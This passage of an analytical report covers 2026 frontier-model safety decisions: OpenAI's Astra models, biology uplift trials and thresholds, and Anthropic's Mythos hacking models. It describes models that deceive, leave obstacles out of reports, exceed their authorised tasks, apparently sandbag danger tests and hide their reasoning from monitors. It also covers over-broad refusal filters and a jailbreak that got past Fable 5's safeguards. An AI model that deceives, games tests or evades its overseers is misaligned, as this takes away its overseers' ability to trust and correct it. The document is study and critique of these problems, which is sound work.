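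OpenAI relied on good test results to make up for the model's less informative reasoning, but researchers need informative reasoning to tell whether good test results are genuine. The results were still useful, particularly those from the coding simulation, but they were weaker evidence than they would have been for a model whose reasoning was more informative.

OpenAI published a great deal about Astra, including unflattering findings from outside testers. But it reported the alignment results without giving a threshold, such as a number of serious flags, that would have stopped the release. The coding simulation covered the company's own staff, and OpenAI warned that it did not directly measure safety among outside users. The public also waited two months for the account of covert underperformance, although researchers had noticed the problem before the release. Investigating such a fault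 properly takes time, but an early warning would have helped customers who did safety research.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in OpenAI's tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

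This decision counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company gave up a planned launch over faults that its own tests had found. It also shows that a model can fail its developer's tests. A failure remains strong evidence even when models recognise tests, as in the Bayesian example. But the announcement included neither the failure rates nor the required standard, so outsiders could not tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

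GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns the ability to speed up AI research.

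OpenAI justified the release by pointing to its safeguards, which it called its strongest yet. It adjusted the model's refusals after finding that some tricks for getting round them had become more effective, expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and limited the version with fewer hacking refusals to a smaller group of approved users. In September, the company had relied mainly on evidence that its model at the time behaved better than the previous one. In November, alignment scores were roughly level, so OpenAI's case for release depended more on the safeguards.

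Failing to report an obstacle is similar to the communication fault that contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. If a user asks for a report based on ten files and the model can open only eight but doesn't say so, the user may make a decision on incomplete evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". The company may well have had good reason to think that GPT-6.2 Astra met its standard for release and that GPT-6.1 Astra did not. But without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra, readers of the September announcement had no benchmark for checking the November decision.

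There were also hints of sandbagging. In OpenAI's own tests of high-level biological skills, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the test and made less effort, deliberately or not. But the two sets of tests may measure different skills, and a newer model can be worse at some things. Matched tasks like those OpenAI used in its study of safety research could help settle this. For example, evaluators could present the same problem once as a danger test and once as routine laboratory work, though this would miss a model that held back equally on both.

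### What staff told Axios

Later in November, Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, they said that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control.

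Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources partly blamed reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to game them. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

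These accounts are anonymous and include no test results, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources also can't show how common the concern is in companies with thousands of employees. But the main claims match what OpenAI has published about Astra, which makes them easier to believe about even more capable models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had set out some of these on 18 November, including a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even at a cost to itself, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased research model took part, supports that point. An unreleased model can't help a criminal who has no access to it, but it can still escape from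 a test or mislead the researchers who rely on it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for one recent model to strengthen its security first.

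## Testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons

OpenAI's tests of Astra mostly concerned what the model might do against its users' wishes. A model can also cause harm by doing what a user asks, if the user wants to make a biological weapon. Developers therefore try to measure, before release, how much a model would help such a person. Asking volunteers to make a real weapon would be unethical, so developers rely on substitute tests.

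### From exam questions to an attack

The cheapest substitute is an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and human experts score about 22% on it. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 56%. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, reported a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But experts wrote the questions in technical language. Inferring danger from the scores requires assuming that a beginner could work out what to ask, notice wrong answers and act on the right ones.

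*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio moved from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. One such test is expert red-teaming, in which biologists plan a fictional attack with a model whose refusals have been removed, then rate how much it helped. This method relies on the biologists being able to tell a workable plan from one that merely reads well. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Experts also know things that novices don't, so their results may overstate what a novice could do.

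A laboratory trial removes some of this guesswork because novices do the physical work themselves. Researchers still have to assume that a harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one, and that paid volunteers resemble people who want to kill.

No experiment covers the step from success in a laboratory to actual deaths. An attacker also needs materials, premises, a way to use the weapon, and enough luck to avoid arrest. In rough terms,

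expected attacks per year = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

If 20 people attempt a biological attack each year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of success, there will be one successful attack every 50 years on average. If a model makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the average interval falls to 36 years. If the model also leads twice as many people to try, it falls to 18 years. Uplift studies measure the change in the chance of success but provide little information about how many people will try.

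### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this type. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks' experience with the trial's main laboratory techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

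The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

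The researchers' main measure, chosen before the trial began, was whether a person completed all three central tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a result at least this favourable to the models about 76% of the time.

None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either, though the cell task came close (68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because people who stay to the end of a trial are not a random selection.

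The clearest sign that the models helped was partial progress on the tasks. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group than in the other group. The model group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner.

The models were least useful where beginners had trouble spotting errors. People who used the models requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to get the request right because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

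### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The trial had only nine successes, so its main comparison was very imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with the models cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without models and 40.4% to succeed with them. About 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12.4%.

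A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%,

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317

So the researchers would need roughly 320 people per group, or 640 in all, more than four times as many as they had. With the one-sided test Hong and colleagues used, which checks only for improvement, they would need about 250 per group. The groups have to be this large mainly because success is so rare. If 30% of novices succeeded unaided, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%.

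The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence). They estimated an 85.5% probability that the AI models helped at all. These results call for caution because the researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but other versions of the statistical model gave similar answers. A modest benefit seems likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for these novices and the AI models of mid-2025.

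That qualification matters because the models changed even during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 on the 28th of the 39 days and to Claude Opus 4.1 on the 35th. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after it first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

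A trial like this cannot inform the decision to release the model it tests. It can help with later release decisions by showing how far exam scores translate into laboratory success, but one trial gives only one data point, and this one is more than a year old.

### Acting on "we cannot rule it out"

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, a month before the trial began, the company was unsure whether the model was dangerous enough to require stronger protections but applied them anyway, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* recounts. These protections, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include filters against dangerous biology questions and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

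OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar step on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its users. The company treated it as High in biology and did the same with GPT-5 the following month. According to a copy of OpenAI's wording kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, the company chose to take precautions although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines High.

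These were *rule-out* decisions: the safeguards go on unless the evidence excludes the danger. The alternative is to wait until evidence establishes the danger, and the same evidence can then lead to the opposite decision. If someone must first demonstrate harm, four successes against five give no reason to restrict Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had to rule out a doubling of a novice's chances, it could not have done so even with the trial's results, which arrived nine months later, because the trial's interval extends to 2.62.

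The best argument for acting this way is that a developer can relax an overcautious filter within days, but nobody can undo an epidemic. OpenAI also had reason to think its safeguards would work. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports OpenAI's finding that a would-be attacker would probably need to question a model repeatedly for weeks or months. That gives a monitoring system many chances to detect the attempt, even if it misses some of the questions.

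Limits on what AI systems will say about biology particularly affect biologists. In October 2026, OpenAI gave approved organisations access to GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that, on a test of knowledge related to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. OpenAI presumably intends some of those refusals, since the questions touch on dangerous subjects, but a student or small clinic without approval also loses legitimate answers.

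Anthropic's filters have been broader still. When someone asks Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, about biology, the system may pass the question to an older model. thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of questions affected is "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic said it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner and would refine the filters later.

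Developers that take precautions may have less reason to find out whether they were needed. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less detail once the matching protections are in place. It would also have put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two danger categories by default, partly because it had not ruled out that category for earlier models. Restrictions adopted because of uncertainty could therefore last for years without anyone resolving that uncertainty.

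### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use them. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team trying to develop a new kind of weapon could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

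Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but was "near the border", and that the model would probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances of success.

The most worrying result came from an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an AI specialist, planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease experts and three were generalists. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three of the experts' teams. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

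Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams were equally good, general teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five (3/6 × 2/5). No teams worked without the model, so it is also unclear how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

However, red-teamers found that Mythos 5 rarely had original ideas, overcomplicated plans and sometimes continued with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. In a separate exercise, five teams each used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

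The verdict also depended on how Anthropic worded the threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By June, the threshold required the model to substitute for scarce experts. A model that materially improves a team's chances seems to meet the April requirement for help, but not necessarily the June one. The April version was stricter about damage, which had to be potentially far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic may not have meant to loosen the rule, but the change makes the two verdicts harder to compare.

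Anthropic's 2026 decision on Mythos 5 is also in some tension with its decisions in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it was in doubt. In 2026 it was again in doubt, but it concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It still responded to the risk by adding new filters for advanced biology and giving vetted users separate access. *Section 2*, another summary of the April card, notes that Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many real decisions now involve such unclear cases and proposes warning levels based on which obstacles a model removes.

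However, filters do not protect against theft. Anthropic kept its security at ASL-3 while acknowledging that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the weights. This gap is serious because CB-2 is about well-resourced teams.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written outside the company, agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the decision might rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the biological risks, although the company had let outsiders examine other dangers.

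In November 2026, Anthropic reported a new expert-team exercise with Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria and the other involved rare-earth metals, with 16 participants in each. In the results, which Thezvi quotes, graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report from either model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

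The low feasibility scores support that decision better than the time estimates do, because a plan that saves three weeks helps little if it won't work. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but people are poor judges of this. In the Boston trial, participants who had models became less convinced over time that the models helped, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

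### Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers disagreed about how much GPT-6.2 Astra had improved at biology. Sequitur Research found large gains, but SecureBio's results were mixed. In SecureBio's tests, the new model did about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and slightly better on another exam, but worse on two others. SecureBio concluded that there had been no distinct jump in ability. According to thezvi's summary, two leading experts found the model weak overall at thinking up threats.

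Sandbagging could explain some of the low scores, but the testers also measured different things. Sequitur's test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). SecureBio's exams mostly tested knowledge, and the two experts were looking for ideas.

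A model can get better at carrying out a project without knowing more or becoming more inventive. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than its predecessor on a general test of scientific work at a computer, which fits Sequitur's result. Sequitur's finding is the more worrying one if the user is a trained biologist who already has a plan. But results from a simulated laboratory are weak evidence of whether a novice could do the work by hand.

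The disagreement had little effect on the release, because OpenAI already classed the model as High in biology and would have needed much stronger evidence to call it Critical. The company says it has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical. At that point, the choice between an exam and a simulated project could decide which safeguards the model gets.

SecureBio's most useful finding was a fault in the model's safeguards. DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone get round those checks. With the outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with full safeguards had refused all along, so the fix mattered mainly for people who might get past the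 filters. The testers could check the repair within days, which is much easier than checking an estimate of uplift.

### Which result would have crossed the line

Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but objected that Anthropic had never said what kind of higher score would have reached that threshold. Without such a statement, the company can find a reason after every exercise to conclude that the results fall just short.

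Developers do set some marks in advance, so the objection is only partly right. OpenAI has an indicative mark of 80% for High on one test of biological knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which it does in case safety training makes the model refuse questions it could answer. Anthropic lists scores that it would consider "notable" on its automated tests. But these marks are not decisive. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold even though it passed marks on both of the relevant automated tests. Anthropic's main reasons came from the exercises with human experts, for which it had published no marks.

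Judging how dangerous a model is by a single score can be misleading. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on a long virology task. The older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Mythos 5 scored 0.77, mainly because its answers were shorter and left out small steps that earned points. A strict cutoff would have classed Mythos 5 as less dangerous, even though Anthropic did not believe it was less capable.

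But unlimited discretion is also a problem. As gentic.news points out, the difficulty of measuring these abilities biases the verdict towards "not crossed". Nobody can safely build the designs to see if they work, so the case that a model has reached CB-2 will always be incomplete.

Anthropic could commit in advance to a default classification instead of a fixed rule. Before its next exercise, it might announce that it will treat a model as CB-2 if the plans average 6 out of 10 for feasibility, or if general biologists match specialists across 20 teams. It could depart from that default only if it published its reasons and an outside panel accepted them. Outsiders could then see how close the next model came to these thresholds. Mythos 5.2 would have stayed well below the feasibility threshold, since no plan scored above 3.

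## Claude Mythos and a skill that serves both defenders and attackers

Anthropic's Mythos models are also very good at hacking, and this dangerous skill is nearly the same as the one used to defend software. Most software contains *vulnerabilities*, mistakes that let an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading other customers' bank records. Defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, and may start by asking a model the same question about the same code. Defenders want to write a *patch*, which repairs the mistake, while attackers want to write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of it.

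Anthropic therefore had to decide who could use the Mythos models. It first gave them to about 50 organisations, then widened access in steps between April and November 2026. The US government intervened in June and interrupted the expansion.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that within weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the fault.

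Anthropic chose those examples, but AISI, the British testing body, tested the model on a fixed exercise, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The exercise simulates a company's computer network, and taking full control of it requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

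*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's later test of a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had finished it three times. The difference could be luck, since two equally skilled versions with nine successes between them would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck, so the model had probably improved. A test of an early version can therefore understate the abilities of the model that customers receive.

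The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also given the model access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. If each of the 32 steps carried a 3% risk of alerting someone who would throw the intruder out, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be 0.97³², or about 38%, and six successes in ten attempts would fall to about two. That rate might still be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of networks.

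AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and expected the model to do better with a higher cap.

Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. An older model might also have found many vulnerabilities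 with that much funding.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that the hacking skills of current models follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. This view is closer to Epoch AI's than it sounds, because the trend is so steep that a model seven months ahead of it, though remarkable when it appears, is ordinary by the end of the year.

### Letting defenders go first

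Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. Its launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations would use the model to secure their own software. The argument was that rivals would soon build similar models and might release them without adequate safeguards, and that repairing flaws before then would leave fewer for attackers to use.

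In an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This count is better evidence than a count of the model's own reports, because Mozilla's engineers had to understand each flaw to fix it.

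Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 *open-source* projects. Anyone can read and use the code of such projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of its findings in these projects as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those findings and judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% to be serious.

Repairs came much more slowly. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers, 75 (14%) had a patch. Many reports were recent, and by convention maintainers get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code with the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

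Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers, but the secrecy made its totals hard to check.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the public ledger of open-source findings nearly five months into the programme. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Garrity puts the fix rate at 0.8%, but most of the findings had not reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,500 that had, about 8% were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would be about 17%, and Garrity could not reconcile that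 count with the ledger's 202.

The ledger also suggests that the model overstates how severe flaws are. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview. One was a real vulnerability, of low severity, and he saw no sign that the model did better than the tools he already had. But curl is an unusually hard test, because people and AI scanners had already searched its code thoroughly.

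Outsiders have confirmed that Mythos Preview finds many real flaws and that people repair them slowly. Nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have exploited some of the flaws.

The head start was also short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's 32-step exercise, with each completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI rates the version that went to Glasswing partners as much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so the exercise understates the gap. But in September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at its Critical level for hacking.

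Five months was enough for a company like Mozilla, which has paid engineers and can send its users a new version of its browser, but it was too short for many volunteer projects. A patch protects people only once they install it, and until then an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations jointly warned that attackers with AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term, because they could exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

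These delays weaken the head-start argument but don't refute it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, the volunteers would have had the same backlog and more attackers would have had the tool. The stronger objection is about who got the head start. The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, though Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools. Organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating its terms, as The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* noted.

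The programme protects more than the organisations in it, since a repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks undersold the programme when he argued, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), that a tool in the hands of 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". But a safer browser does not help a small hospital if the hole is in its own ageing booking system.

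### One model at two levels of access

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public, but it released one on 9 June. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before, and said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The work may have been almost finished on 2 June, but a reader of that day's announcement would not have guessed that a release was a week away.

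Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and its classifiers passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

The split let the public use the model's better coding and scientific reasoning without its full hacking skills. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8 in the company's tests, because the classifiers kept passing hacking tasks to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. As long as the classifiers worked, the public release added little to the hacking ability people could already get.

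### The order that took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order was an export control, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

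Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a report by Amazon researchers had led to the letter. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

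Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. By this account, the marginal risk was close to zero, since an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could have used an older model. Anthropic objected that a recall for such a narrow fault would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

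Most of what is known about the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the fault as minor. The government may have had other reasons. An official who hears that someone has bypassed the safeguards on one of the strongest hacking models cannot tell at first whether the bypass works narrowly or broadly, and a pause of a few days to find out would be easy to defend. The actual pause lasted almost three weeks, and defenders using Mythos 5 also lost access, although the Amazon report was about Fable 5.

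Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The underlying model had not changed, but the new classifier interrupted harmless coding work more often than the old one.

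Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to avoid further delays. The company began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared score would have given both sides more to discuss that Friday than a letter without details, but someone would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

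### A thousand wrongful blocks for each attack

The extra interruptions were a predictable result of looking for something rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of ten million requests:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate (9,999,900) | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

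The filter blocks about 1,050 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Catching 99% of the malicious requests would barely change this ratio, because nearly all the blocks come from wrongly blocking 1% of a huge number of legitimate requests. Halving that 1% error rate would halve the ratio.

A filter that wrongly blocks a thousand requests for each malicious one it stops can still be worth using. If each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, users lose about 170 hours for each malicious request stopped. That loss is worth accepting if the request would have helped someone shut down a hospital's computers, but too high if the same person could have got the answer from Claude Haiku 4.5.

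Anthropic sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, so that they are still likely to catch a dangerous one that is slightly disguised. It made this *safety margin* much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a rate of wrongful refusal, and it covers biology and chemistry as well as hacking. It is also measured per session. A 1% chance of a block on each request would interrupt about 5% of five-request sessions, so the illustrative filter may be fairly realistic.

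Independent testing gave a higher figure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in the main index of Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. The tasks test economically useful work, so presumably almost all of those blocks were mistakes. However, the tasks may include more technical questions than ordinary users ask.

How much a block affects a user also depends on what happens next. In Anthropic's own apps, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which is often good enough. Developers who connected to Fable 5 through their own software got only a refusal, unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

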